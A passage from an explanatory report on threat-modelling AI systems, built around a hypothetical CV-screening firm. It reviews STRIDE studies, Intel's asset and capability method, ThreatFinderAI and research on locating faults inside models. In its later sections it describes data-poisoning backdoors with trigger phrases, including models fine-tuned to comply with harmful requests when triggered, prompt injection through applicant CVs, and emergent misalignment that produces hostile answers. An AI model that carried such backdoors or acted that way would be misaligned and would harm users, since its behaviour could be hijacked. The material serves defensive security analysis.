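| Mbaka and Tuma | Per element | 40% | not measured |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Per interaction | 43% | not measured |

The gap between 62% and 49% is statistically significant, and it goes against the idea that analysts find more by examining connections. Tuma and Scandariato suspect that the interaction variant's more complicated reference chart held the students back. Comparisons between the experiments are less reliable because each used its own marking scheme. In the replication, for example, at least two teams submitted long lists of threats without proper descriptions, which the researchers marked as incorrect.

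In the last column, "existing" threats are those in Microsoft's catalogue of threat trees that applied to the system. Scandariato and colleagues counted one as overlooked if it didn't appear in the team's report. The students therefore missed roughly two-thirds of the applicable threats in a catalogue they had in front of them. Threats outside the catalogue couldn't count as overlooked, so the students may well have missed a higher share of all real threats.

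Students may do worse than professionals, and none of these experiments had a group that worked without STRIDE, so they can't show how much the method helps. There is some indirect evidence that it helps. Scandariato and colleagues' third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after the analysis. At first they assumed that the system had some kind of login, but afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted transmission and sessions that expire. However, there were only four teams, and they had also had more time to think about the system.

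The best evidence from industry suggests that a team should decide what matters before it looks for threats in the diagram. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues worked with 15 participants at two automotive organisations to compare ordinary STRIDE with a version that begins by analysing assets and then follows scenarios through the system. Both approaches produced the same number of threats in the same time, but the people who started from assets found twice as many high-priority ones. The study was small, but its findings fit the earlier advice to start with objectives.

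It is less clear how much the drawing itself contributes. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to tell real threats from made-up ones in a list. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, they considered the data-flow diagram more useful, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy. The students were checking threats that someone else had listed, so a diagram may still help people find threats.

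### Whether the diagrams are too simple

*Security Threat Modeling: Are Data Flow Diagrams Enough?* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) argues that the symbols in data-flow diagrams don't express four kinds of information that an analyst needs. It acknowledges that people can learn the few symbols quickly without any knowledge of software engineering, and that they can start with one large circle and divide it up later.

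The first is precise security concepts, and their main example is the trust boundary. A trust boundary can mark a difference in privileges, the place where an attacker might be, or which programs run on the same network. The firm's diagram already mixes meanings, since one dotted line shows where outsiders begin and the other shows where a different company's servers begin.

Data is also poorly described, because it appears only as labels on arrows. A reader can't tell which data is sensitive, whether two arrows carry the same data, or whether the receiving program will treat what arrives as data or code. Sion and colleagues point out that confusing data with code causes one of the oldest problems in web security, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. In the firm's diagram, the arrow labelled "prompt" carries both the programmers' instructions and a stranger's CV, without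 distinguishing them.

The remaining gaps are dependencies on lower layers of technology, such as the encryption that protects a connection, and which machine runs which program. When a diagram lacks these details, people write them in separate notes or keep them in their heads, and a second team will probably make different assumptions. Sion and colleagues want a more expressive modelling language to make the analysis repeatable, but they accept that it would be harder to adopt and that some systems don't need it.

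Practitioners mostly reply that people actually use the simple diagrams. Faily, Scandariato and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*, agree that the diagrams' limited meaning makes them hard to reason about, but warn that enriching them endangers their simplicity and take-up. The paper's co-authors include both Sion and Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, so the two sides' views are close. Shostack also recommended the critique on the Shostack + Friends Blog and asked readers what a trust boundary meant to them. Simplicity mattered at Microsoft because everyone on a development team takes part in threat modelling, which Microsoft explains by saying that they understand their own feature best.

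For the example firm, the practitioners are probably right. The firm has eight people and no security specialist, so its staff are unlikely to learn a formal modelling language, but they can put most of the missing information in a few notes beside the drawing. The most valuable note would record who wrote each part of the prompt.

### Help from language models

Software can now read those notes as well as the diagram. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses a language model to list threats, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which works from a diagram and STRIDE. They used two applications that other developers had made insecure on purpose, with 70 known flaws between them. Both tools received the same diagrams and descriptions, and an expert judged whether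 any of the resulting threats matched each flaw.

At its best, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws, while Microsoft's tool covered 39. Adding project documentation seems to have helped. On the larger application, a banking system with 63 flaws, ThreMoLIA covered 46 from the basic input, 54 with the documentation, and 58 when Adamov and colleagues merged the results of two runs with documentation. This supports Sion and colleagues' view that diagrams omit information that analysts need, and suggests that ordinary documents can supply some of it without a new notation.

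The comparison favours ThreMoLIA in some ways. Its best score on the bank application combines two runs, while Microsoft's tool ran once, and the scoring did not penalise threats that matched no flaw. The training data for GPT-5, the underlying model, may also have included the two applications, although Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce that risk.

Ten of the bank's flaws are in its AI customer support service. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, while ThreMoLIA's best runs found them all. Both tools were given the service to analyze, so Microsoft's tool probably missed the flaws because its list of threats had no entries for them. ThreMoLIA uses both STRIDE and lists of threats written specifically for AI systems.

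## Asset lists adapted to AI systems

If Microsoft's tool lacked entries for AI threats, the obvious remedy is to add them. Several groups have catalogued AI assets and what an attacker can do to each, so that security staff can keep working from inventories. With this approach, the example firm would keep its draft scope and add the missing rows.

### Early catalogues

*AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), an early catalogue from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sorts assets into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts such as access-control lists. Its entries are much more specific than those in the firm's draft scope. For example, training data, test data, the engineers who prepare data, the company that provides a pre-trained model, and the process of labelling examples are all separate assets.

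ENISA describes 74 threats to these assets, including accidents as well as attacks. It treats biased data as a breach of integrity that can lead an automated system to classify people wrongly. The ten-point regional bias, which had no row in the STRIDE table, therefore has at least a heading here. But ENISA mostly leaves identifying vulnerabilities to later work, because they depend on the particular system, and it expects the asset list to need time to mature.

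In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), Mauri and Damiani adapted Microsoft's STRIDE checklist to machine learning. An analyst using their method works out how each asset can fail, links each failure to STRIDE threats and to the security properties it endangers, and then chooses safeguards. Their longer paper, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022), illustrates the method with one case from a European research project.

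### Intel's assets and capabilities

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), by three Intel employees, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, makes the strongest case for repairing asset lists. They object to frameworks in which a team starts from a known attack and checks whether it would work on a particular product. The team then has to re-examine its product, including parts that belong to other companies and that it can't see, for every new attack. In the Intel method, the team examines the product once and records what an attacker could do to each AI asset. It can then compare that record with any number of attacks.

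The method has eight types of asset, and the example firm has all of them or could have.

| Asset type | In the firm's tool |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The prompt, including the CV |
| Outputs | The score |
| Output details or explanations | Any reasons or confidence figure that come with the score |
| Dataset | The 20,000 past decisions |
| Model parameters | The weights, and the values the model computes as it runs |
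| Validation or monitoring criteria | The standard a model must meet before the firm uses it |
| Validation or monitoring results | Test reports |
| Hyperparameters | Settings for training, such as how strongly each example adjusts the weights |

The firm's draft scope has no equivalent of the last three rows. Test reports are easy to overlook, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that an attacker can learn from them where a model is weak. If a report showed that the tool scores one region's applicants ten points too low, it would be worth protecting the report as well as acting on it.

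The Intel method splits confidentiality into four ways of reading an asset and integrity into four ways of writing to it. With availability, that makes nine capabilities.

| Kind | Capability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Inspect | Read the whole asset |
| Reading | Partially inspect | Read some of it |
| Reading | Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from how it behaves |
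| Reading | Monitor | See whether and how often someone uses it |
| Writing | Make arbitrary changes | Change anything in it |
| Writing | Make limited changes | Change part of it, or change it only within constraints |
| Writing | Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset |
| Writing | Contribute | Add data to it without being able to read it |
| Availability | Withhold | Prevent others from using it |

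"Contribute" is the most useful addition. Every applicant adds a CV to the prompt, but none can open or edit the instructions, so the firm would probably say that only its programmers have write access. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider the ability to contribute unusually common and damaging in AI systems, because it is enough for prompt injection and for some ways of poisoning training data.

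A strong capability usually includes weaker ones. For example, someone who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also read and delete it. Someone who can only contribute data is much more limited, and can influence the asset or infer things about it only through that data.

### How power spreads through a system

Attackers often control only part of an asset. Under the Intel rule, power over a component gives power over the whole asset, but typically a weaker kind. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a training dataset from two sources, one trustworthy and one controlled by an attacker. The attacker can make only limited changes to the controlled source, because they have to get past the people who label the data. The attacker can't see the trustworthy source at all. This amounts to the ability to contribute to the combined dataset.

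An attacker's capability over one asset can also extend to assets that depend on it. Arbitrary changes to the training data can influence the model, and arbitrary changes to an input can influence the output. Falsified test results can influence the training settings that developers choose next. If one model's output becomes another's input, an attacker's influence over the first model can extend to the second.

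Suppose one of the firm's clients supplied 200 of the 20,000 past decisions (an illustrative figure), and a recruiter there altered a few of them beforehand. An employee of the firm looks over the records before loading them, so the alterations have to be plausible. The recruiter can therefore make limited changes to 200 records and can't see the other 19,800. The recruiter can contribute to the dataset as a whole and, once the supplier's systems have trained the model on it, can influence the model and, through it, the scores.

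An altered record can also reach the model without retraining, because the tool retrieves past decisions for the prompt. The firm might well miss this if it thought of the decisions only as training data. Applying the rules to other people gives a short table.

| Who | What they can change | Power over the whole | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Their own CV | Contribute to the input | Influence the score |
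| Recruiter | A job description | Contribute to the input | Influence the scores for that job |
| Client that supplied 200 decisions | Its own records | Contribute to the dataset | Influence the model |
| Thief with the firm's secret key | The training data, by retraining the model | Make arbitrary changes to the dataset | Influence the model |
| Dishonest employee of the supplier | The weights | Make arbitrary changes to the parameters | Influence the scores |

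This improves on the crown-jewel ranking, which listed the model as an asset the founders should protect but didn't list whom to protect it from. The first three people in the table need only the access the firm already gives them, not a stolen password or a software flaw.

### Components from other companies

The last row concerns servers that the firm can't inspect. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues want a team to describe such components in the same terms as its own, by writing down what an attacker might have been able to do to the component before it arrived. The most pessimistic assumption is that the attacker could have done anything. The team may assume less if it can give a reason, such as records of where the component came from, its producer's reputation, or the amount of outside research on it. The researchers would trust a large AI company's infrastructure more than that of an anonymous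 account on a public website.

This would let the firm replace "the supplier secures its own servers" with more precise statements, such as "We assume that no outsider can change the weights" and "We accept that strangers may have contributed to the original training data." Another customer of the same supplier could reuse both statements, although the consequences would differ from product to product.

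The reasons behind such statements can be weak. If many people use a model without complaint, that is some evidence that it works, but much weaker evidence that it has no hidden backdoor, since a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. Records of origin, such as a bill of materials listing what went into a product, would be better evidence, but the firm would need the supplier to provide them.

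### Matching attacks to the record

The adversary footprint is the record of who can do what. Separately, the team or an outside expert builds a knowledge base of attacks and the minimum capabilities each one requires. A simple algorithm then checks each attack against the footprint. If every requirement has a capability in the footprint that satisfies it, the attack is in scope, and the algorithm lists the weaknesses that supply those capabilities. Otherwise the attack is out of scope, and the algorithm records which requirement was not met.

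The main worked example is a backdoor in an image filter that blocks offensive adverts. The attacker wants any advert with a faint visual pattern to pass. This requires two capabilities:

- contributing to the training data, so that some harmless adverts in it carry the pattern
- making limited changes to later inputs, so that the attacker's offensive adverts carry it too

An attacker with only one of these fails, for instance one who has poisoned the data but can't afford the advertising space. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe several ways to reach the data, including tampering with it in storage and compromising the software that prepares it for training. They enter only "contribute" in the knowledge base because it is the least an attacker needs, and an entry requiring more would miss some versions of the attack.

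This separation saves work because, when researchers publish a new attack, someone adds it to the knowledge base once and each team reruns the match against its existing footprint. The firm could also copy the explanations of unmet requirements into its scope statement as reasons for leaving something out. The Intel group has built software that does the matching but was still assembling the knowledge base when it published.

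The results are only as good as the labels, though. Suppose the dishonest recruiter adds an odd phrase to several successful CVs among the 200 records, hoping the model will learn to reward it, and a friend later puts the phrase in an application. The recruiter meets the requirement to contribute to the training data. The friend controls the whole CV, but the CV is only part of the prompt, so the firm has to translate this into a capability over the whole input. The Intel paper offers two precedents, classing full control over a subset of raw data as "limited changes" to the dataset and full control over one component of a prompt as only "contribute".

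The second precedent is closer, but if the algorithm followed it, the backdoor would be out of scope, because "contribute" ranks below "limited changes". That would be a mistake, since the friend only needs to write one phrase. A specialist could correct it by adding a separate entry for language models with a lower requirement, but an eight-person firm would probably just see the attack listed as out of scope, with a reason beside it.

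A mechanical match can also flag attacks that no likely attacker could carry out, because the published algorithm checks whether the footprint contains each capability but not whether one person, or people likely to cooperate, hold them all. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do advise teams to distinguish attackers by their level of access, so the firm should keep the "who" column when it runs the match.

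### Intel's two cases

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the method to Enterprise RAG, a system that uses a company's documents, email and chat to answer questions. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, as the firm's tool does with past decisions. Separate filters check the text before the system builds the prompt and after the model answers.

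The team lists the system's assets, including source documents, the searchable database, fine-tuning data, users' questions and the system's answers. It then considers what an attacker could do to each, such as copying sensitive content from the database, corrupting its entries or adding false ones. The team concludes that the documents and database are well protected but that cleverly worded questions could get past the filters, so it should focus on that weakness.

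This is a sensible conclusion, but the case study doesn't test it. The study includes no attempted attack, count of threats or comparison with another method. The analysis also departs from the nine capabilities at the critical point, where it lists the "ability to bypass prompt filtering mechanisms" as one requirement for the attack. The company needs to know whether anyone has that ability, but a list of assets and permissions can't show this, because it depends on how the filters respond to particular wording.

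The method is more convincing in the paper's other case, an AI agent that writes and compiles software. An attacker asks the agent to use one of the company's internal software packages. The agent adds the package's name to the project but doesn't specify the company's private store, so the build program looks in a public store, where the attacker has published malicious code under the same name. The analysis traces the attack through a file, a command and a download, and an engineer could block it at any of them. For example, the company could require a person to approve new packages, or force the build program to use the private store. The model's behaviour still matters, but the company can prevent the harm without predicting what the model will do.

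### A tool for non-specialists

The Intel method assumes a security team. von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, built a free tool, ThreatFinderAI, to help people without one. They criticised STRIDE-AI because analysts had to link assets and threats by hand and because nobody had tested it with users. ThreatFinderAI has seven steps:

1. The user names the most important asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
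2. The user draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets.
3. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing.
4. The tool looks up threats to those assets.
5. The user decides which threats are relevant.
6. The tool suggests safeguards.
7. Experts estimate the cost of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place.

The lookups use a knowledge graph, a database of links between items. It connects types of asset and stages of development to threats from ENISA and two other public catalogues, the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE's ATLAS. A user who draws a training dataset therefore sees data poisoning suggested as a threat, even if they have never heard of it.

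In the final step, experts give low and high estimates of the cost of one incident and the number of incidents, and say how confident they are. The tool fits a log-normal distribution to the costs, which allows for occasional very large losses, and a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of separate events, to the number of incidents. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing from both distributions 100,000 times, and reports the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the losses.

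von der Assen and colleagues tried this with a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The tool suggested six threats to the confidentiality of customer data. After setting aside those that concerned model development or that the firm already faced, the team concentrated on leaks through the prompt and through the output. It planned to remove names from prompts automatically and have someone review each letter, then estimated what could still go wrong. The amounts are in Swiss francs, rounded to the nearest thousand.

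| Incident | Number in ten years | Cost of each | 20% level | 50% level | 80% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 69,000 | 140,000 | 234,000 |
| Loss of customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 1,177,000 | 1,822,000 | 2,667,000 |
| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 0 | 292,000 | 582,000 |

The outputs look too high for the inputs. The estimates, made with 95% confidence, allowed for at most one dispute costing no more than 300,000 francs, yet the tool gives a one-in-five chance of losing more than 582,000 francs, roughly the cost of two disputes. Even if the calculation were perfect, the result would rest on estimates that von der Assen and colleagues say nobody can verify, because there is so little data on AI incidents. The exercise is probably most useful for showing a company which of its guesses matter most, in this case those about the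 loss of customers.

An adviser would check each of the law firm's letters, so the firm didn't treat errors in them as critical. The CV firm's tool sends invitations without such a check, so the firm would have to name the integrity of the scores as its main concern. That concern is much harder to express in a few rows of costs.

### The user experiment

The main test of ThreatFinderAI used a real healthcare platform that trains models on clinical data. Four experts, two in conventional security and one each in AI security and data science, first analysed the platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people without security expertise then watched a video tutorial, learned about the platform and analysed it with the tool. Two had master's degrees in data science, three had bachelor's degrees in software or information systems, one was a pharmacist and one a lawyer.

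The experts judged that four of the seven participants had found all the relevant threats: both data scientists, one software graduate and the pharmacist. The participants' ratings on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged about 62, which von der Assen and colleagues consider acceptable.

It is striking that a pharmacist matched a panel of experts, especially given the STRIDE students' results. But the tool's knowledge graph contains 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts found, so someone could match the experts by accepting every suggestion without understanding any of them. Von der Assen and colleagues say that users still have to discard the less relevant threats, but they don't report how many irrelevant ones each person kept, which we would need to know to rule this out. The experiment also had no group working without the tool. It supports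 the modest conclusion that a good catalogue can remind non-specialists of threats that experts have already identified.

### Choosing safeguards

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE guide, helps organisations choose security controls for the threats they have identified. The controls come from NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies already use. The guide identifies 100 controls that AI may affect and divides a system into its environment, AI platform, models and data. For each threat, a table shows which controls apply to which of these four parts. The guide also supplies questions for interviewing the people who run the system.

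A hundred controls is far too many for the example firm, but the guide's advice on outside services is useful. Customers and providers often split responsibility for a control, so they have to establish who does what. In the example, the supplier would restrict access to the weights, and the firm would restrict who can edit the past decisions.

Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that risks remain after the controls are in place. They recommend checking data before use and testing continually to counter data poisoning, but warn that the data a team treats as correct may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative. For poisoned models, they say attacks may escape even vigilant monitoring because there are so many attack routes and nobody knows them all. They also leave fairness and reliability out of scope as not directly related to security, so a team could follow the guide completely and never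 look for the regional bias.

### Who can influence a model, and how much

In *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments* (2025), Senior and Taylor try to bring fairness into an asset-based method. They extend Spyderisk, a tool that works out how one problem in a system leads to another, by adding "loss of fairness" to the things that can go wrong with data. A chain of problems can then begin with biased records, without an attacker. This is probably the best available fix for the regional bias, because the Intel footprint covers only what an adversary could do, and the employee who loaded the biased decisions wasn't an adversary.

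In the most fully described chain, incorrect training data makes the training algorithm unreliable, which corrupts the model's parameters. The corrupted parameters make the model unreliable, so its predictions are inaccurate. Validating the model can break the chain if it reveals the error. However, "inaccurate" could mean one wrong score or thousands, and the chain doesn't show which applicants would receive them.

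"Influence" has the same weakness. In the Intel method, a thief who replaces all 20,000 decisions and a recruiter who alters a few of them can both influence the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues often write of quantifying an attacker's power, but they rank capabilities rather than measure them, and the rank "influence" covers very different degrees of power. Their backdoor example does specify which outputs change, namely those whose inputs carry the trigger, but that detail comes from the definition of a backdoor, not from the rules about components and dependencies. An ordinary bad record has no trigger, so the detail wouldn't help there.

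Permissions in ordinary software don't measure harm either, but someone can usually trace the consequences. If a payroll clerk can edit one employee's record, that person's pay may be wrong by whatever amount the clerk typed. Nobody can trace the effect of a changed hiring decision this way. The change might do nothing, or it might lower the scores of applicants at other employers who resemble the person in the record in a way no one at the firm has considered.

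This affects how the firm scores the risk, because the same row of the footprint can lead to outcomes of very different severity. Suppose the firm rates the likelihood of a dishonest recruiter at 2 out of 5. If the altered records slightly reorder one client's shortlist, the impact might be 1 and the severity 2. If they push down one region's applicants at all 30 employers, the impact might be 5 and the severity 10.

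The firm could measure the influence of one client's records by fine-tuning the model once with them and once without, then comparing the scores the two versions give the same test applicants. If all 30 clients had supplied records, measuring each client's influence would take 31 training runs. The results would apply only to the records the firm has now, not to those a dishonest recruiter might write next year.

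## Why a learned model's failures have no single location

If the firm retrains its model without one client's records, it can see how much the scores change. It still won't know where in the weights those records had their effect, or whether anyone could undo the effect without retraining.

Asset inventories work best for localised failures, which an engineer can trace to one component and repair there without changing behaviour elsewhere. Software engineers make this idea precise. *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (2018), a study of tools that find and repair bugs automatically, defines a fault's location as a file, a method (a named block of code) or a line. A tool succeeds at the line level if it flags any of the faulty lines.

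People often say that nobody can locate a learned model's failures in this way, but that runs together three separate claims:

- Nobody can find the fault in one part of the model.
- Nobody can repair the fault by changing one part.
- Nobody can trace the fault to one cause in the training data.

Researchers have found exceptions to all three, though mostly in small models or for failures quite unlike the firm's regional bias.

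### How a network stores what it has learned

Language models are neural networks, which process their input in layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number, its activation. If every neuron stood for one recognisable property of the input, an assessor could list a network's parts much like a server's. Some neurons do, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in an image model that respond to curves. In large language models, however, such neurons seem to be rare, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

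Most properties, or features, have a distributed representation, in which many neurons each carry part of the information. If we treat a layer's activations as coordinates, two neurons give a point on a page, and 4,000 neurons give a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues describe each feature as a direction in this space. In some language systems, for instance, taking the point for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" leads to the point for "queen".

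A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, because a strong signal along one direction also registers faintly along its neighbours. This interference is tolerable if most features are absent most of the time.

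Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

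These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a later review, reports that the arrangements vary with the training objective and the data, and that real language models store some quantities along curves or across several dimensions. Treating each feature as a single direction is therefore a simplification.

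### Deleting one feature of three

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show why superposition makes repair difficult. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours as its illustration. For the firm, suppose the features are an applicant's region, a career break and management experience, and the model stores them as arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the others:

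- region = (1, 0)
- career break = (−½, √3/2)
- management = (−½, −√3/2)

To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies the stored point's coordinates by those of the feature's arrow and adds the results. If only the region is present, the stored point is (1, 0). The check for region gives 1, and the other two each give −½. The network then turns negative numbers into zero, so it recovers the right answer even though the arrows overlap.

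Suppose someone tries to remove the regional bias by deleting the region direction, which means setting every first coordinate to zero. The career-break arrow becomes (0, √3/2) and the management arrow becomes (0, −√3/2). Each arrow's squared length falls from 1 to ¾, and the two arrows now point in opposite directions.

For an applicant with both a career break and management experience, the two arrows add up to (−1, 0) before the deletion, and each check gives ½, so the network registers both features. After the deletion, the arrows add up to (0, 0), the same point as for an applicant with neither feature. The repair to region has therefore damaged how the model handles two unrelated features.

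A real model has many more dimensions than the toy case. If *N* features of length 1 point evenly in all directions in *d* dimensions, deleting one feature's direction removes a total squared length of *N*/*d* − 1 from the others. In the toy case, this is 3/2 − 1 = ½, or a quarter from each of the other two features. With 40,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, the total is 9, spread over 39,999 features, so each loses about 0.02% of its squared length on average. Losses that small may well be harmless. However, features don't always spread out evenly, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that correlated data can produce clusters. An applicant's region probably correlates with their university and first employer, so deleting the region feature's direction could remove much more than the average from those two features.

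### Finding the fault

The best evidence that a fault can have a location comes from memorised mistakes. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which they had given 10% of the images a random wrong label, which a network can reproduce only by memorising it. They then switched off neurons one at a time, always choosing the most important one left, until the network's answer for a given image changed. This often took only about five neurons, and fewer for memorised images than for correctly labelled ones.

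Those neurons were scattered over several layers. When Maini and colleagues reset a single layer and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, the network usually still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their memorised wrong labels. Most layers were therefore unnecessary for the memorisation. To help find the mistake, an inventory would have had to list the network's neurons rather than just its layers, and searching it would have been slow.

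*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, concludes that networks store memorised data in particular places but finds no clear consensus on the specifics. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) studied language models that had memorised wrong labels in 12 text-classification tasks and found that how a model stored these labels depended on the task.

Memorised exceptions are probably the easiest failures to locate. If one strange CV in the firm's training file caused trouble, someone with access to the weights might be able to find the few neurons responsible. The regional bias is different, because the model learned it as a general pattern from many records.

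### Repairing it in the same place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether an engineer who has found where a model stores something should make the repair there. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly.

The researchers located each fact with causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model put a probability of 0.923 on "Seattle". Adding random noise to the name "Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. They then copied internal values from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. If copying from some layers raised the probability of "Seattle" again, those layers were carrying the fact.

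Next they used an editing tool called ROME, which changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average score was 99% at layer 6, the tool's usual target, and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

Causal tracing was almost useless for choosing where to edit. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and two other kinds of edit, using several editing tools, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.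 They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

Editing one layer nearly always worked, so the finding is more encouraging for repair than it first appears. But each edit replaced the answer to one short factual prompt. The firm has no single answer to replace, because its complaint concerns the scores given to thousands of applicants whose CVs have little in common except a region. Hase and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold for larger models or other forms of knowledge.

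### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on computer code with security flaws, and the models gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course. The code alone therefore can't have been the cause, and someone who checked the two training files only for flawed code would have found no difference between them.

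Later work has reproduced the effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) fine-tuned four models on three narrow sets of harmful examples, and between 16.67% and 35.00% of their answers were misaligned. The study then used a tool designed to separate superposed features. Only 7–27% of the features changed, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. But most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with misalignment and concerned things like the structure of a conversation, so they don't clearly locate the failure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, call the effect "broad (yet uneven)" across test questions, so a short test could easily miss it.

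*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* comes closest to finding a single location for a general tendency. It identifies a small group of directions that existed before fine-tuning and that four unrelated subjects shared. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency.

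So a broad failure can have a compact internal cause, which weakens the claim that such faults can't be found. Finding the cause doesn't mean the firm can repair it, because the measure that worked in these experiments had to be in place during training. Only the supplier could do this for the firm's model, and somebody would first have to know which directions to block. But the firm can test behaviour unrelated to its hiring records, such as whether the fine-tuned model still refuses requests that the original refused.

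### Tracing a failure to the training data

Measuring the effect of each of the firm's 20,000 records by retraining the model without it would take 20,001 training runs. Researchers have therefore developed approximations, notably influence functions, which estimate each record's effect without retraining. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found these estimates fragile and, on larger networks, inaccurate.

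Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, estimate which training examples influenced a text the model has produced. They train the model slightly towards the text and slightly away from it, then see which training examples it predicts better or worse. Their method beats earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call the general problem fundamental and open. Checking attributions also takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which attributes a model's grammatical ability to its training sentences, needed about 5,700 GPU hours to check its attributions by retraining.

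Different methods of training data attribution can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their preferred claim. If the firm and a client disagreed about whose records had caused a bias, each might be able to produce an analysis that attributed it to the other's records.

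Even perfect attribution might not identify a single decision that caused the failure. Suppose that 5,000 past decisions each lowered the scores of one region's applicants by 0.002 points, for a total of ten points (real effects wouldn't add up so neatly). The firm couldn't measure the effect of removing any one decision, and each might look defensible on its own.

### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

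By contrast, a failure from data poisoning has a distinct cause. An attacker placed examples in the training data, often to install a backdoor, as in Intel's image-filter example.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make models trained on more data harder to attack. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 20 per weight. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

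The attack worked on every size of model tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's data. It did not succeed with 100 documents. Within this range, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the firm's situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave similar results. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally, even when the researchers used phrases that resembled it. The firm therefore shouldn't assume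 that a client who supplied only 200 of its 20,000 decisions supplied too few to poison the model.

These results have limits. The behaviours were simple, further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from initial training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed, so the figure of 250 does not apply in every case.

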